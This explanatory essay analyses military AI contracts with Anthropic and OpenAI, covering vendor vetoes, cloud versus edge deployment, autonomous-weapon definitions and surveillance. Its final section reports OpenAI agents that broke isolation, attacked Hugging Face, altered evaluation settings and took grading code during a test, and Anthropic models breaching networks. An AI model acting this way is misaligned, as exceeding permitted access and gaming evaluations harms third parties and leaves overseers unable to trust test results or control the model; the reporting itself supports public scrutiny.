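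Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had said publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Still, if only the vendor can grant exceptions to a rule, the vendor has a say in emergencies.

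The model's unpredictability adds to the worry. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An honest vendor's classifier can also fail. Anthropic's best commercial classifier flags one in 2,000 requests. At that rate, it would block about five requests in an operation that made 10,000. Military requests resemble dangerous ones more than most commercial traffic does, so the actual number could be much higher.

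These arguments are stronger against a remote control that can interrupt an operation than against a written limit that the customer knows about before signing. Claude Gov had no such remote control. Lin accepted that the Department may choose any AI vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it move off Claude. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that contractors had built Claude into their own systems, and that the Secretary could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use by every main contractor.

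The two courts disagreed mainly about who should bear the risk of being wrong, and less about technology. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary must decide how to "balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it had weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. That comparison leaves out the people the limits were meant to protect, such as Americans who might be surveilled. They have no contract with the Department and would not know if it broke a contract containing those limits.

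The public is poorly protected by either a company's veto or officials who judge their own compliance in secret. Nobody elected the company, and it may give way to keep a customer. An inspector general or a court could read a classified model's logs and report violations without needing the power to halt an operation. This would provide the verification that OpenAI promises, from a body with legal authority to decide what is lawful, and it would work on servers that the developer cannot reach.

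### The operator as a source of risk

Another weakness of developer control is that it restrains only outsiders. A developer can ban a customer's account, but it runs the accounts of its own staff and AI agents. It can retrain the model, remove its classifiers or use it for months before releasing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so keeping the weights away from customers could not have prevented the break-in.

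A developer may also be tempted to use its control against competitors. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reports that Anthropic reversed a policy in June 2026 after complaints that the policy had "sabotaged" researchers' work. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that developers accused the company in late November of interfering with competing AI projects. The accusations do not establish that Anthropic did so, but a company that hosts a model its rivals use has the means and a motive to interfere with their work.

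Anthropic has also restrained itself. Wright reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the delay. No customer or contract required the delay, and Anthropic can decide when to end it.

Developers could apply their classifiers, logs and reviews to internal use, but the reviewers would then work for the company they were reviewing. Customers can't easily check for themselves, because a hosted model can change between requests. The Department could test its static copy of Claude Gov before using it and rely on it staying the same, because the isolation that kept Anthropic from seeing how the Department used the model also kept Anthropic from altering it.

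## Where a model runs and where it acts

OpenAI also argues that a model in a data centre cannot run a fully autonomous weapon, whoever operates the servers. This argument does not depend on OpenAI being able to see what the Department of War does or to stop it.

### OpenAI's argument

In its statement on the agreement, OpenAI wrote that a cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". Katrina Mulligan, who defended the deal publicly as OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote on LinkedIn, "Deployment architecture matters more than contract language." She argued that if OpenAI offered its models only through a cloud API, they "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware".

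The argument has four steps:

1. A fully autonomous weapon has to make decisions in battle, where it cannot depend on a connection.
2. The model that makes those decisions must therefore run on board the weapon.
3. OpenAI's agreement keeps its models off edge devices.
4. OpenAI's models therefore cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

If the argument is sound, cloud-only deployment is a stronger safeguard than a classifier or a usage policy. A classifier can miss a request and a customer can violate a policy, but a drone cannot get an answer from a server it cannot reach. How much the safeguard prevents depends on what "powering" a weapon covers, which OpenAI does not define. The term might or might not include a model that chooses the target but does not fly the drone.

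### Whether weapons can stay connected

Experience in war partly supports OpenAI's starting point. DroneDJ (2026) argues that each drone in a swarm must carry significant processing power because battlefields are full of electronic interference, bandwidth is limited and communications can fail. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, said on Schneider's podcast, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that Russian forces constantly jammed Ukrainian pilots' links to their drones. Ukrainian forces have tried connecting drones to their pilots with kilometres of fibre-optic cable, but the cable can be cut. Some of their drones can also finish an attack alone if jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre.

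In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak doubted that anyone would realistically power a killer drone from the cloud, but he was still glad that the contract prohibited it.

These examples show that a drone needs some ability to operate on its own when it loses its link, but it may still have a link for the rest of the flight. If jamming cuts off a drone for the last 30 seconds of a ten-minute mission, a hosted model can still direct it for the first 95% of the mission, including while it searches for a target.

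Some weapons also have much better connections than a small drone over a front line. A gun that defends a base can use a cable that runs inside the fence. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, could be wired to servers on board. Even a drone's radio link would stay intact if the enemy had no jamming equipment. So although dependable connections are rare in some wars, an autonomous weapon can sometimes rely on one.

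### Why Anthropic rejected a similar compromise

Anthropic considered the same idea before its own negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports, citing a source familiar with the talks, that someone suggested the Pentagon could promise to keep Anthropic's AI in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. The models might then combine intelligence before an operation but would not make the decisions to kill.

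Anthropic replied that the line between cloud and edge had become more of a gradient. Commanders can now coordinate drones through mesh networks, in which devices relay one another's messages, and these networks can include cloud data centres. The military also has a reason to keep drones as connected as possible, because the best models are in the cloud and a better connection makes the drones more capable.

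The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* adds that a Pentagon programme, Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, is moving computing closer to the fighting. Anthropic reasoned that if a model makes battlefield decisions, it makes no ethical difference whether its server is in Virginia or in the war zone. This fits the company's main worry, that its models were not yet reliable enough for such decisions, because a model is as likely to mistake an ambulance for a military truck in either place.

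The main reply is that a connected weapon is easier to control. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) points out that cloud networks could run automated decision-making, but also make a system easier to command, or to cut off if something goes wrong. This is an advantage over a drone that runs its model onboard. If a hosted model starts choosing civilian vehicles as targets, someone with access to the servers can stop it for every drone at once.

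Cutting off the model does not recall drones that already have their targets. A drone built to finish its attack when jamming breaks the link may do the same when its own side breaks the link. Whoever runs the servers also controls the cutoff. On a military cloud that may be the Department, in which case the cutoff protects against a malfunction but not against a use that the Department wants and OpenAI opposes.

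### How delay limits a hosted model

Even a perfect connection takes time. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres up, and the request and the answer must each travel up to it and back down, which takes about 480 milliseconds in total at the speed of light. Real networks are slower because their equipment has to route each message.

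The model also needs time to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes two seconds to examine an image and reply, and that the drone flies at 30 metres per second.

| Connection | Least time for signals | Model's time | Total | Distance the drone flies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, 2,000 km | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.02 seconds | 61 metres |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.48 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.48 seconds | 74 metres |

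If the drone needs a steering correction every ten milliseconds, a hosted model cannot steer it over either connection, because the signals alone take too long. Even a model that answered instantly would have to be within 1,000 kilometres of the drone by fibre.

By contrast, the satellite link can be fast enough for choosing targets. If officers have an hour to decide which of 200 parked vehicles to attack, the model could examine them one after another over the link in a little over eight minutes, or in seconds if several copies worked at once.

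The same comparison can be made for other tasks. The times below are also illustrative.

| Task | Time available | Can a hosted model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone stable and on course | 10 milliseconds | No |
| Following a moving target under jamming | A fraction of a second, with no link | No |
| Sending a drone in flight to a new area | 10 seconds | Yes, while the link works |
| Turning a commander's spoken order into instructions for drones | 10 seconds | Yes, if the commander has a link |
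| Ranking 200 possible targets before launch | An hour | Yes |
| Writing software for the drone | Weeks | Yes |

Cloud-only deployment rules out using a frontier model for tasks that need the fastest reactions, mostly flying and aiming, which small specialised programs can do. A model in the cloud can still make the slower judgement about whom or what to attack. According to Horowitz, that judgement is what typically worries AI safety researchers, who do not want AI to decide who lives and who dies.

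### A hosted model and a small one on board

A designer can divide a weapon's decisions among more than one model, but the second step of OpenAI's argument relies on one model making them all. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that drones like those used in Ukraine often carry a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, running a small vision model. That model makes split-second judgements about the camera images, while everything else happens in the cloud.

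A person selects the target for the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself. If a hosted model selected the target instead, no human would take part after the start of the mission. The model would stay in its data centre, and the drone would not need a better computer.

A source with knowledge of the negotiations made a similar point to The Verge, whose report Transformer quotes. Even if a machine on the battlefield makes most of the final decisions to kill, most of the decisions leading up to them involve powerful software in the cloud. OpenAI's technology could therefore support every step before a strike without a guarantee that a person oversees the strike itself.

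Hosted models already have roles close to this. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The report shows that a military can use a language model for targeting without putting it in a missile or a drone, but it does not show that Claude selected targets without human review. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

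OpenAI's work on drones, as described, is more limited. In a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, its technology would translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites two people familiar with the project who said the technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. According to The Decoder, several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation because they were concerned about integrating it into weapons.

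Translating orders is a narrower task than choosing targets, but the difference between them depends on how exact the orders are. An order to fly to a set of coordinates leaves the model almost nothing to decide. If a commander says "stop the vehicles near the bridge", the model has to decide which vehicles are meant, how close counts as "near" and what "stop" means. If commanders gradually gave vaguer orders, the model could end up deciding more even though the project's official division of work stayed the same.

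A hosted model can also help before anyone builds the weapon. It can write the drone's software or label thousands of images to train the small vision model, and the finished product then works without a connection. The 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained cover refining frontier models for work in areas including "autonomous systems". Keeping the weights in a data centre does not prevent such help, though OpenAI could forbid it by contract or train its models to refuse it.

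### Where the cloud ends

The agreement's exclusion of edge devices also depends on how that term is defined. It clearly covers a phone-sized computer inside a drone and leaves out a warehouse of servers in Virginia. A military could also put a rack of servers in a ship, an aircraft or a shipping container beside a command post. That is harder to classify, because the rack is as near to the fighting as many edge devices, but users reach it over a network, as they would a distant data centre.

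These intermediate cases undermine the steps of the argument that depend on distance. If the servers are 20 kilometres from the drones, a signal in a fibre makes the round trip in 0.2 milliseconds. Local radio links may be harder to jam than a satellite connection, and the operator can place more relays nearby. A model that took two seconds to answer would still be too slow to steer the drones, but it could choose targets for them even when outside communications were cut off.

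The matter remains open because OpenAI's published statement does not specify where the servers may be or which machines may connect to them. According to The Intercept, a contract document dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Sending engineers there shows that OpenAI expects its hosted models to be useful close to military operations, though it does not put a model at a headquarters.

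Mulligan's assurance about hardware has a similar gap. A program that manages drones could use the API to send a hosted model a description of what the drones' cameras see, then automatically pass the model's instructions to the drones. Mulligan might say that nobody had integrated the model "directly", because it would not be inside the drones' hardware, but the drones would still follow its instructions.

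Keeping the weights out of the drone prevents an enemy who shoots it down from recovering a frontier model from the wreckage, and it prevents a soldier from copying the model off the drone.

### How Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, treats a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without human intervention, as Horowitz explained to Schneider. A person may still decide to activate the weapon, and remains responsible for that decision.

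This definition covers more than robot soldiers. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. If too many missiles approach a ship at once, an operator can let the Phalanx select and hit them automatically. The Phalanx's software follows fixed rules and contains nothing like a modern language model.

Other weapons fall into the directive's semi-autonomous category. For example, a pilot may fire a missile at what appears to be an enemy radar. The missile travels some distance, switches on its own sensor, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises it after launch, even if the radar is on a hospital roof.

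Horowitz is reasonably sympathetic to OpenAI's distinction between cloud and edge. In his view, a system that works only through the cloud almost by definition cannot power an autonomous weapon, because effective autonomous weapons generally will not have data links. But his definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person intervenes in selecting and engaging the target, not on whether the weapon has a data link. He expects engineers to build effective weapons without links, which could change if they found a way to keep those weapons connected.

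A hosted model could find a truck in satellite images and send its position to a drone. The drone could then fly there, recognise the truck with its small vision model and destroy it without a person checking the choice. If the weapon system consists of the drone, the network and the server, it would have selected and engaged a target without human intervention, but if it is only the drone, it would have attacked a target supplied from outside. OpenAI's conclusion could be correct under the narrower definition even though no human chose to attack that truck.

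Requiring a human to approve targets does not remove the difficulty, because an officer may approve one without studying it. As Transformer explains, Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. According to Horowitz, the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields such weapons. Other Pentagon rules and the laws of war determine how commanders may use force.

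The dispute is harder to settle because OpenAI and Anthropic use less precise terms than the directive does. Horowitz complains that nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous weapons". Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, criticises OpenAI's promise not to let its models "direct" autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder, she thinks the word would allow a model to be part of such a weapon as long as it did not make the final decision.

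Whether these weapons exist depends on the definition. Under the directive's definition, they have existed for decades. The *New York Times*, in an article quoted by Transformer, said that weapons able to stay in action for long periods and identify, rank and pursue many kinds of target without human action had yet to appear. By August 2026, according to The Intercept, the same newspaper was describing fully autonomous drones that ran machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. An OpenAI policy restricts only OpenAI's models, so a military can put a different model on board such drones.

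OpenAI's staff have to interpret its red lines in practice. By late November 2026, Caroline Zier led that work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes her as an experienced Pentagon official.

Language models may be absent from weapons for now because of their own weaknesses. Horowitz doubts that one could pass the Pentagon's review even if engineers could fit it on board, and to his knowledge the Pentagon was not trying to get Anthropic to build such a weapon. He worries more about senior officials who trust AI too much when planning operations. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, for instance, combines information from many sources on a dashboard for commanders and may produce increasingly specific recommendations. Those commanders can work in offices with excellent internet connections, where cloud-only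 deployment gives no protection.

### Surveillance needs no edge device

Mass surveillance consists largely of analysing data, which a model can do wherever the data can be sent. A camera or phone records a person's movements, a company sells the data, and a server compares it with other records. None of these steps requires a language model on the camera or phone.

OpenAI's answers reflect this difference. The company cites its safety stack, its cloud-only deployment, the contract and existing law when asked whether the agreement would let the Department power autonomous weapons. Its answer about mass surveillance of Americans is almost the same but omits cloud-only deployment. In both answers, it adds that its own personnel will be involved. OpenAI is right to omit the cloud from the second answer, because a data centre is the most convenient place to analyse records in bulk.

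Suppose a government agency has purchase and location records for a million people, condensed to 2,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens in total. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a hosted model could read all of them for under $10,000. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each person's records would need about 83 years of full-time work. The model could run overnight, and a half-second delay, which would ruin a drone's steering, would not affect the analysis.

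This kind of analysis was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI on bulk data about Americans, which could include their chatbot questions, search histories, movements and credit-card transactions. Anthropic's leaders refused. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that they had offered to let the National Security Agency use their technology on classified material collected under foreign-intelligence law. In return, they wanted a legally binding promise to leave unclassified commercial data on Americans alone, which the Pentagon would not give.

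The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a 2021 *New York Times* report that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and searched it without a warrant. Asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon collect or analyse commercial data on a large scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 government report that described the practice.

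Here too, the answer may depend on a definition. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider building files on private citizens from government and commercial databases to be "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic. But Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that a group of readers who studied national security law also found wide loopholes in the rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

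Controlling who uses the model matters more for preventing surveillance than controlling where it runs. OpenAI's agreement excludes the Department's intelligence agencies, and Barak notes that it does not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI either. If OpenAI can enforce those exclusions, they keep the model away from some of the agencies most likely to analyse surveillance data. If one of those agencies got an account, the model would be much more useful for surveillance, even though it would still run in the same data centre.

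### Agents act through their tools

Weapons and surveillance are examples of a more general problem. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running programs, browsing websites or sending messages. Scientific American describes agents that can process vast datasets, identify patterns and act on their conclusions. The model may stay on one server while its tools affect computers and people anywhere they can reach.

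In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

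OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". According to its account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into other companies' networks during testing, according to The Intercept.

The agents did not need to run on Hugging Face's computers to break into them. Keeping a model's weights on its developer's servers therefore does not confine its actions to those servers. OpenAI could stop its agents by shutting them down on the servers where they ran, but that would not undo what they had already done.

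An agent's connections and permissions determine what it can affect. On a server with no tools and no outgoing connection, it can influence the outside world only through the people who read its answers. With an email account, it can write to strangers, and with a password to a power company's control system, it might be able to cut off electricity. An air gap would keep it from reaching the public internet, but it could still use whatever was on the closed network.

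The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to deploy agents broadly across the battlefield, according to The Decoder. A cloud-hosted agent with permission to send missions to drones could act at the edge even if OpenAI never installed a model there. To support its claim about autonomous weapons, OpenAI would need to disclose which military systems can act on its models' answers without waiting for a person.
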